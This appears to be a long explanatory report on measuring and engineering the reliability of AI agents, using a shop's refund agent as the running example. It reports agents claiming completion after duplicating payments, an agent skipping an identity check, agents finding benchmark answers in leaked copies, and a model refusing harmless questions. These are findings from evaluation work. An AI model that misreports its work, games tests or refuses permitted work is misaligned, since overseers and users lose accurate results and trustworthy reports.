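Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was from 0 to 100. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help staff choose which results to check, because it is the same for successes and failures, so its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker is close to this example. It succeeded in 80.0% of runs and scored 0.80 on calibration but only 0.54 on discrimination.

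Self-reported confidence is a weak measure because the wording of the question can influence the answer. The researchers chose it because companies that use hosted models usually can't see the internal scores that other methods require.

#### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{compliance}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

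A language model rates the severity of each breach as low, medium or high, which counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks and another commits a high-severity breach in 1%. Both score 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1 both equal 0.01, which is subtracted from 1.

Including that score in the average would make matters worse. If the agent with the grave breaches averages 0.85 on the other three dimensions, adding its 0.99 would raise its overall score to about 0.89, even though it might pay one refund in a hundred to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate hard limit. A safety score should also come with a count of the serious breaches, since an agent that commits them can still score 0.99. The score is also uncertain because nobody has established how accurately the judge, GPT-4o, rates harm.

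### What the study found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times without changes, then tested reworded instructions, tool faults and changed formats. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which may make agents look steadier than they are at the settings companies use.

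They also had to repair the benchmarks. In the airline set, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. A wrong key distorts the success rate and also makes an agent that solves a task and says so look overconfident. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in an input file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, so the team blocked access to both.

The table shows the range of scores in Princeton's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks.

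| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0 |

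Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved markedly, meaning that newer models' confidence is closer to their overall success rate. But discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

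The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4. All the models added since the preprint were more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

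Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the overall reliability score is calculated. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in half its runs, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. Consistency doesn't fall if the agent goes straight from always failing to always succeeding. Robustness had little room to rise because it was already close to its maximum for many agents. On GAIA, an agent with a success rate of 25.7% has an overall reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with a success rate of 62.8%, has 0.79. Few buyers would prefer the less accurate agent. The small gains in the score therefore don't mean that users encounter nearly as many failures as they did two years ago.

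The same effect may explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ. But smaller models also fail more often, and an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent.

### Why faults and format changes looked harmless

Most agents scored close to 1 for tool faults and format changes, but other 2026 tests that changed tools and data found large losses. The tests differed in what they changed and when.

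The fault test was mild. According to the published code outline, the test software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent on about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one fault reaching the agent is about 19%, compared with 89% without the retries.

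Nine-tenths of the faults in this test were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, all of which produce explicit errors. The other tenth were truncated, malformed or empty results. The test did not include plausible wrong values, which agents in other tests handled much worse than explicit errors.

The format changes were moderate. For example, `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". The agent received the new tool definitions before its first step, and the software translated the new argument names back before running each call. High scores are expected under these conditions, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found almost no loss from renamed parameters when the contract was up to date. The large losses came from information that misled the agent, as in AgentPerturb, or changed halfway through a task, as in SWE-Shift. Rabanser and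 colleagues acknowledge that their changes leave out new API versions, database migrations and shifting document layouts.

A high environment score is therefore evidence only that the agent can read an unfamiliar format when its tool contract is correct. It doesn't show how the agent would handle an unannounced update.

Rewording had more effect, particularly on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers think it has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question slightly may follow an entirely different line of search. Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases themselves. GPT-4o wrote them with typos and abbreviations, and the published procedure describes a filter for very short ones but no separate check that each version kept every detail.

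### Does enough capability make these metrics redundant?

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a company can keep those tasks away from it, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time. They don't consider this a practical reason to concentrate on capability and let reliability follow, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

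In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate how accurate an agent would have to be before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. For high-stakes work without supervision, they suggest 99.9% to 99.999%. If the shop's agent handled 1,000 refunds a day, it would make ten mistakes a day at 99%, one a day at 99.9%, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They note that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring full reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

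#### Evidence that capability brings reliability

The six agents with the highest overall reliability in Princeton's tracker are also the six most accurate. Accuracy and reliability are even more closely related in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 newer models on easy questions. Ranking the models by accuracy on a single try gives almost the same order as ranking them by how often they answer a whole family of questions correctly every time. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places.

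*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, running two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The paper concludes that a stronger model mainly improves reliability.

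#### Evidence that the two can separate

Reliability can also improve while the range of problems a model can solve stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points across five scenarios, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. Kelly and colleagues found something similar when they let models reason for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success on whole families of questions rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, although it could already answer at least one question in almost every family.

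Some failures also come from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions, which alone lowered its whole-family score by 4.4 points.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger open models made fewer errors per step, but the correlation with size was modest (0.36), and no model was perfect on any non-trivial task. The paper argues that every model must therefore fall below any fixed reliability target if the task is long enough. That follows only if agents don't repair their mistakes, though the study found they rarely did.

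#### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about what capability means. If it means solving a task at least once, reliability is clearly a separate property, and much of the recent progress has been in reliability. If it means the average success rate, the objection is largely right about outcome consistency, which has to rise as that rate approaches 100%.

The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. A success rate on unchanged tasks doesn't measure what happens after a tool update, and it gives a misnamed folder the same weight as a deleted database. In AgentPerturb, a general capability index poorly predicted how much a model's performance dropped when its information changed. Even the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* fell short of the accuracy that would settle the matter, though the exam's questions were chosen to catch errors.

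### A checklist for a reliability report

A report should describe the agent as it will be deployed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) proposes a profile for each deployment, covering the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and operating environment. A model that can move money poses a different risk from the same model with read-only access, and a new model version or tool can make the profile invalid.

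The examples below are for the shop's refund agent, with invented figures from 200 tasks and eight runs of each.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Versions, permissions, dates and grader, and which changes the test left out | Tested rewording, renamed fields and outdated policies, but no changes during a task |
| Repeats | Tasks, runs per task, average success and pass^k | Average 96%, pass^8 81% |
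| Intervals | A 95% interval for each main result | 94% to 98% |
| Loss by type of change | Both success rates, and tasks broken and gained | Rewording: 96% to 94%. Outdated policy: 96% to 71% |
| Cost in the tail | Median and 99th percentile over all runs | $0.04 and $1.90 |
| Awareness of error | How often the agent reported a problem when it failed and when it succeeded | 38 of 64 failed runs, 45 of 1,536 successful ones |
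| Severity | A count of each kind of breach, with the worst case | Nine wrong amounts, one refund to the wrong customer |
| Thresholds | A minimum for each item, set before the test | Not approved: the limit for wrong customers was zero |

Confidence intervals have to treat tasks, not runs, as the independent observations. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct 0.073.

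Stress-test results should be reported in separate rows from ordinary results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, advises against averaging the two, since the average would depend on how many stress tests the team included. The survey also recommends checking the steps an agent took, because an agent can reach the correct result even when it skips an identity check.

Measurements should include the resources used by failed runs. The resource metric among the twelve metrics covers only successful runs, so it misses an agent that loops until it reaches its limit. For agents that act on real systems or keep memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability. For the shop, that means recording whether staff can reverse a wrong refund and whether they can stop the agent while it is working.

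#### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it works on its own. Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy, which the table applies to refunds.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Read and suggest | Drafts a reply for an employee |
| T1 | Help with single actions that a person starts | Fills in one refund form on request |
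| T2 | Carry out several steps, with approval for every material action | Prepares a refund and waits for approval |
| T3 | Handle the whole task and ask for help when uncertain | Pays clear cases and passes on doubtful ones |
| T4 | Act without approval inside limits that software enforces | Pays refunds up to $100, while software blocks larger ones |

The tier also affects which metrics matter most. At T2, a person can catch a wrong refund if the approval screen shows the right order and amount. At T3, the agent decides when to ask for help, so poor discrimination means wrong refunds go through unseen. At T4, nobody reviews a payment before it happens, so the limits on severity have to hold even when the agent doesn't recognise its mistake.

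In the draft by Hsu and colleagues, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average. Testing alone usually can't show that a serious failure is rare enough. To establish with 95% confidence that an agent pays the wrong customer in fewer than one run in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 independent runs without that error.

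## Building an agent that tolerates change

Testing shows how often a change breaks an agent. A team can make these failures rarer or less harmful by designing the software that surrounds the model so that a renamed field or a lost reply either stops the run or does no damage. Five design choices address the failures described so far, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Researchers have measured safe retries in thousands of runs, while the evidence for fixed workflows is mostly that companies already use them.

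### Put fixed rules in ordinary code

A language model can work out that 28 days is less than 30, but it may not do so on every run. Ordinary code gives the same answer each time. So in the refund agent, the model should read the customer's message, identify the order and judge whether the complaint describes a fault, while code should compare the dates, look up the price and set the refund amount.

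This also reduces the number of steps at which the model can go wrong. In the earlier example of a 20-step task with 99% accuracy per step, moving 12 of the steps to code that never fails raises overall success from 82% to 92% ($0.99^8$).

Many companies build agents that follow a workflow people have laid out in advance. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilot use, and 16 of the agents worked this way. One of them helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. The model carries out each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. The study did not compare fixed and open-ended versions of the same agent,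 so it doesn't show how much reliability a fixed workflow adds.

A fixed workflow takes engineering work and is rigid. It can't handle a case that nobody foresaw, such as a customer who returns half an order. Code also can't correct a wrong input. If the model miscopies a date from the order record, the code will calculate correctly but reach a wrong decision, so the code should read the record itself.

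### Check arguments before a call and results after it

Many of the silent failures in earlier sections went undetected because no software compared a tool's input or output with what the task needed. Before a call, a program can check the tool's name, the required arguments and simple limits, such as a refund no larger than the price. After the call, it can check that the required fields are present and that their values are possible. If a delivery date is in the future, for example, the program should stop the run.

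When a check fails, the error message should include what to fix. An agent that receives only "Invalid request" has to guess, but with "Unknown argument `order_id`, use `order_ref`; no money was paid" it can correct the call and know that retrying is safe. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found with their repair layer that agents make good use of such detail.

Clear errors also rarely lead agents to repeat actions. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models on six simulated business services and graded them against a record of everything the services had done. When a service plainly reported a fault, such as an outage or a renamed field, agents duplicated an action in 0.4% of runs.

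These checks can't detect a value that is possible but wrong. If a field is renamed, a strict check also stops every refund until someone updates the list of required fields, even if the agent could have handled the new name. For payments, a stopped run usually does less harm than a wrong decision. For a draft that an employee will read anyway, a strict check may not be worth the interruptions.

### Read the current state before a write and confirm it afterwards

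Rereading a record just before writing to it protects the agent against changes made since it first read the record. Showing the agent the current record made a large difference in the clinic test by Kadu and colleagues. Someone else could still change the record in the short time between the read and the write. A conditional write guards against this because the service applies it only if the record is still the version that the agent read.

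Reading the state again after a write helps when the reply is lost. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that, after an unclear error, checks whether the action has taken effect and repeats it only if it has not. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Under the heaviest faults, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20%, and the share that completed the task rose from 64% to 100%.

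The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was told to retry without checking. The test also used only one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per condition. Strong models already check without a wrapper. In Li's test, six frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the service carried out the request but the reply was lost. With a protective layer that made similar checks, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once rose from 59% to 76% for a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5.

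The models avoided duplicate actions partly because each of Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

A confirmation has to cover a record's contents as well as its existence. In the second task by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, a fault could leave an invoice in the table with some fields missing, and a check that only looked for the row would have passed it.

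The main limit of reading before repeating an action is that the read may return out-of-date data. Many services take seconds or minutes to update their search results and lists. In Li's runs where a reply was lost, agents that read before repeating an action duplicated it 13.4% of the time when the list lagged behind and 0.8% when it was current.

### Make a repeated action harmless

Idempotency keys, which predate AI agents, prevent a request from being carried out twice when the first reply is lost and the caller tries again. The key is a label that the caller attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without acting again. For example, if an agent sends a refund request three times under one key, the service pays the refund only once.

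Li tested four models with two versions of the same services. In the original version, only two of the eleven write actions that could cause duplicates accepted a key, and in the other version all eleven did. The table shows how often a run produced a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Few keys | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
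| The service carried it out but reported a failure | Server error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still on its way and took effect later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The service carried out half of a batch | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults tested, the rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to.

Checking whether a request succeeded cannot replace idempotency keys while the request may still be on its way. Suppose a refund times out and the payment records show nothing. The request may have been lost or may still be waiting in a queue, and the agent cannot tell which. Retrying is correct if the request was lost, but if it is still queued when the agent retries, the refund is paid twice. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this unless the service guarantees a maximum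 delay.

Waiting works when there is a guaranteed limit on how late a request can take effect. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Software that automatically attached idempotency keys achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

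#### Who should manage the key

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if every attempt uses the same key. In Li's late-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused one. Both retries for which the agent made up a new key also paid or posted twice.

Models can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents the valid key for a timed-out request along with an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. The test covers four tasks and wordings that the researchers picked, but it gives a reason to let the scaffold handle the key instead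 of the model. The scaffold can create one key per refund claim, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

A key tied to the claim is safer than one that depends on when the request is sent. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues computed their keys from the agent, the action, its contents and a time window, so a retry that falls into the next window gets a different key and loses its protection. Services also discard keys after a while. Under *RetryBench*'s rules, a key lasts 24 hours. After that, a retry is justified only with proof that the first attempt failed and can't take effect later.

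The main drawback is that the service has to support keys, which an agent's owner can't always arrange. Some tools are designed so that repeating a call is harmless. The refund call in Li's services acts on a particular charge, so repeating it does nothing, whereas a tool that sends $39.90 to a customer would send it again. Teams should also check whether their network software retries timed-out requests without informing the model. When Li added software that does this, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

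#### Saving progress

Long tasks need the same protection when a run crashes halfway. Before each write, the scaffold saves the intended action and its key, and after the write it saves the result. When the task resumes, the scaffold skips actions that have a saved result and retries any action whose outcome is uncertain, using its original key. In the table's batch row, adding a key let the service continue an interrupted batch where it had stopped, and duplicates fell from 25% to zero.

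Restoring the agent's conversation and files does not undo a payment. Li mentions AgentRewind, which returns an agent to an earlier point but reads the results of outside calls from its log instead of repeating the calls. A saved plan may also rely on facts that have since changed, so the agent should check the current state before it continues. Reversing a mistake afterwards is a weaker remedy, because a customer whom the shop charged twice and then refunded has still been without the money.

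### Limit the steps and ask a person when evidence conflicts

The last design choice is when the agent should stop or hand off to a person, which covers cases the other choices can't settle. A step limit stops an agent that is looping or has strayed from its task. If two sources disagree, for example when the customer gives one delivery date and the record shows another, a person can decide which to use.

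Companies rely heavily on both. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the best-known figures come from even fewer systems.

| Finding | Share | Systems behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
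| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Another model evaluates the output | 52% | 31 |

*Measuring Agents in Production* describes the 74% as agents that depend primarily on human evaluation. But teams could select several methods, so the figure shows only how many use human evaluation at all. The version presented at ICML in 2026 repeats the headline percentages. The data predate the current models, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and events. The survey did not follow projects that failed, so it can't show that short runs made these agents succeed.

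#### What the lost autonomy costs

Requiring approval for every action catches the most errors but gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The shop agent's invented test results illustrate the trade-off. The agent reported a problem in 38 of its 64 failed runs and in 45 of the other 1,536. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, a review takes two minutes, and the reviewer catches every error.

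| Policy | Reviews per day | Staff time | Wrong refunds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 hours | 40 |
| Review only the runs in which the agent reports a problem | 52 | 1.7 hours | 16 |
| Review every refund | 1,000 | 33 hours | 0 |

Selective review removes 60% of the errors with about 5% of the work. Whether 16 wrong refunds a day are acceptable depends on the kind of error. A shop might tolerate slightly wrong amounts but still require approval for any payment to a new bank account. Real reviewers also miss errors, particularly when nearly everything they see is correct.

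Delay is often acceptable. Among 53 deployed systems in the survey, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. That is too slow for a customer on the phone but fine for a refund handled by email.

Selective review is weak when it relies on the agent to ask for help, because an agent that has not noticed its mistake won't ask. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the 1,279 runs in which they had duplicated an action. Software should therefore check wherever it can whether dates, amounts and policy versions match, and send the case to a person when they don't.

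A safeguard can also make an agent less likely to ask a person. Li's protective layer sent the model a notice that the layer would verify the outcome before any identical retry. With that notice, GPT-6 Sol asked a person in 3% of late-request runs, down from 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the layer couldn't detect a request that was still on its way. When there was no way to check, frontier models asked the simulated operator in 87% of runs with such faults and duplicated 13% of the actions, compared with 28% to 31% of comparable actions that they could check themselves.

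### The refund agent after a renamed field

The first section described an order record in which `delivery_date` is renamed `delivered_on` and an agent uses `dispatch_date` instead. Suppose this happens with a kettle that left the warehouse 34 days ago and arrived 28 days ago. The refund is due, but an unprotected agent may refuse it.

In the protected version, the model decides which order the message is about and whether it reports a fault. It then calls one function, which does the rest:

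```python
def refund(claim):
    order = orders.read(claim.order_id)            # current record
    require_fields(order, "delivery_date", "price")
    if days_since(order["delivery_date"]) > 30:
        return "Not eligible: delivered over 30 days ago"
    key = saved_key(claim.id)                      # same key every time
    payments.refund(claim.order_id, order["price"],
                    idempotency_key=key)
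    return confirm_refund(claim.order_id, order["price"])
```

The third line stops the run. Its error can list the missing field and the fields that arrived, so an engineer sees the new name at once. The agent has neither paid nor refused the claim, which can resume after the fix.

It would be more dangerous if the payment service renamed `idempotency_key` to `request_key` and ignored arguments it didn't recognise. Refunds would still work, so the fault would stay hidden until a reply got lost and the agent retried. If the service had no other check for duplicates, it would then refund the same order twice.

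| Check | `delivery_date` renamed | `idempotency_key` renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | Catches it if the code reads the record, misses it if the model supplies the date | Misses it |
| Arguments before the call | Misses it, because the lookup is a valid call | Catches it if the contract is up to date and the check rejects unknown arguments |
| Results after the call | Catches it, because a required field is missing | Catches it only if the service returns the key it stored |
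| Reading the state again | Misses it, because the second read returns the same record | Prevents a second payment if the first one is already visible, but not if it is still on its way |
| Safe retry | Misses it, because nothing fails and nothing needs repeating | Fails, because this is the protection that the rename has removed |
| Step limit | Misses it, because the wrong run is short | Misses it |
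| Asking a person | Catches it if a rule compares the customer's date with the record | Catches it if every payment that times out goes to a person |

No single check covers both cases. The most direct test for the second is to send the same refund twice with the same key on a test account and count the payments.

### Training on varied conditions

The five choices don't change the model, but a team that trains its own model can also expose it to faults during training. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers vary friction, textures and sensor noise in a simulator so that the robot works more reliably in real conditions. Two studies from May 2026 applied this idea to agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward for correct attempts makes similar behaviour more likely.

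Zhou and colleagues, who created AgentRobustBench, took a published training recipe for a model with 3 billion parameters and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The alterations included typos, duplicate tool names and misleading notes about a tool's speed or cost. Accuracy on altered tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed at about 64%.

The researchers left runtime errors such as timeouts out of the training to see whether the benefit would carry over to them. These errors lowered the original model's accuracy by 31.5 points and the trained model's by 23.1 points, about 27% less. A second test left out the misleading notes instead. Accuracy on them rose from 18.8% to 23.0% after training on the other alterations, and to 30.3% when the training also included the notes. Training on the other alterations alone thus produced a little over a third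 of the gain. Duplicate tool names remained as harmful as before, even when the training included them.

The trained model did better on runtime errors because it gave up less often. Failures without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, but failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. The benchmark rewards a correct retry after every error and has no penalty for repeating an action. In a payment system, a more persistent model could do harm unless retries are safe.

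In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on multi-step tasks. They simulated users who were vague, contradictory or long-winded, and tools that failed or returned truncated, misleading or padded results. Training began without noise, and the software added more only when the model's success rate with noise came within 5 points of its rate without it. At least half of the attempts at each task stayed free of noise. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for Qwen3-32B after this training and after ordinary reinforcement learning.

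| Customer-service domain | Clean test: ordinary → noisy training | Noisy test: ordinary → noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.6 → 60.3 | 37.7 → 43.2 |
| Airline | 46.5 → 49.5 | 39.0 → 46.0 |
| Telecom | 43.9 → 45.4 | 39.3 → 43.4 |

The model improved on both tests, but noise still lowered its retail score by 17 points, compared with 21 before. The gradual approach mattered in a food-delivery test with a smaller model, where the full method reached 21.5% success, compared with 16.0% for training without noise and 13.3% for adding noise to every attempt.

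These results provide less evidence about unseen changes than those of Zhou and colleagues. The test tasks were new, but the noise came from the same two sources as in training, users and tools, and the main experiments didn't reserve any type of noise for testing. Several of the researchers had also helped design the noisy benchmark.

Few companies are set up to use either method. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without training them further. Teams avoided training partly because they would have to repeat it whenever they switched to a new base model. The studies of the two methods also used models well below the current frontier, and frontier models may have less to gain.

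### Self-repair and repairs that only look right

After an API change, a coding agent can also repair the program that uses the API. This saves an engineer's time, but a person or an automated test has to check that the repair is correct. If the check is weak, a bad repair can pass, and a program that was obviously broken will then run but produce errors that nobody notices.

For example, suppose an agent repairs the refund code by using `dispatch_date` in place of the missing `delivery_date`. A typical test order, sent and delivered last week, falls within the 30-day limit by either date, so the repair passes. The mistake shows up only with an order like the kettle, whose dispatch date is outside the limit and whose delivery date is inside it.

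In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 73 tasks from documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. For each task, they assembled possible repairs from documented pieces of code, ran them on the real software and judged them with hidden tests. They then applied the kind of check a team might use before a release.

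When the check used only typical inputs, it accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that the researchers wrote from the release note to test the documented change cut this to 6.5%, without blocking any more correct repairs. The percentages depend on which wrong repairs are in the collection, and with a larger set they were 27.8% and 4.5%, so the size of the drop is more informative than the starting point.

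In a further experiment, models wrote complete programs. The table covers the wrong programs that ran without an error on a typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted with the release-note input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 of 137 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 of 174 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 of 199 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna made far fewer mistakes, but the check caught a smaller share of them. Its 23 wrong programs come from only nine changes, so the last row is uncertain. Still, a team that moves to a stronger model can't assume its old check will catch the remaining errors.

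#### Better checks for a repair

Asking the model to test its own work was not a reliable substitute. The models generated their own test inputs and expected outputs, and the expected outputs were often wrong. Tests based on them would have rejected 61 of gpt-oss-20b's 94 correct programs and 23 of Luna's 176. If the business rule has not changed, it is safer to run the old program on the old version and use its output as the expected result.

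A model can still help choose the inputs. A separate run of Luna, which saw the release note but not the program, wrote up to three inputs per task. With these inputs, the check accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs in the first collection. The researchers also had Luna mark the inputs for which the old result no longer applied. It marked many of the inputs that revealed the change, and leaving out the marked inputs raised the share of wrong repairs accepted to 15.7%.

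A single input tests only one point, so it misses some errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added 297 wrong repairs that were hard to detect because nearly all of them matched the old program on typical inputs. The release-note input missed 31 of these and Luna's inputs missed 24, but only 10 got past both. Many of the undetected repairs had a slightly wrong limit or constant, so the refund rule needs tests on days 29, 30 and 31 as well as a clear case on each side.

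The method needs a release note and a working copy of the old version. A silent change has no note, and the supplier of a hosted service may switch the old version off, so a team would have to save real requests and responses beforehand. In seven of the 73 tasks, none of the available options was a safe repair, and the right result was to stop and report the problem.

A lenient test server can also hide a wrong repair. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, three of six repairs completed their main request but failed a stricter check. All three tasks required a fresh login after the change, but the repaired programs reused an old access token and the simulated server accepted it.

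## Releasing updates and monitoring the agent in use

The safeguards in the refund agent protect it in the form in which the team tested it. After the launch, the shop will reword its prompts and move to newer models, and its suppliers will change their services. Change control means recording and testing every such change before it reaches customers, and keeping a way to undo it. Software companies have long done this for program code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on parts that can look too minor to need it:

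- Prompts and skills. One clause about the form of an answer can stop a model from calling a tool.
- Default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it acts.
- Tools, including the text of their contracts.
- Memory handling, which is what the scaffold keeps, summarises or deletes as a conversation grows.
- The model version.

A new model may need different prompts. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of agents that diagnoses problems in recommender systems. Its prompts are stored with version numbers and tested against past results before each model upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can also update hosted models without changing the version number. A team therefore needs to rerun its tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

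### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| In effect | Change | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
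| 26 March to 10 April | Delete old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Tell the model to write less | Shorter output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after about five weeks the company restored the previous default.

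The change to memory handling contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it made an edit or called a tool. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an idle hour that copy is gone and the servers must reprocess the whole conversation, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point to shorten it. Instead, the software deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current job. It kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the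 cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

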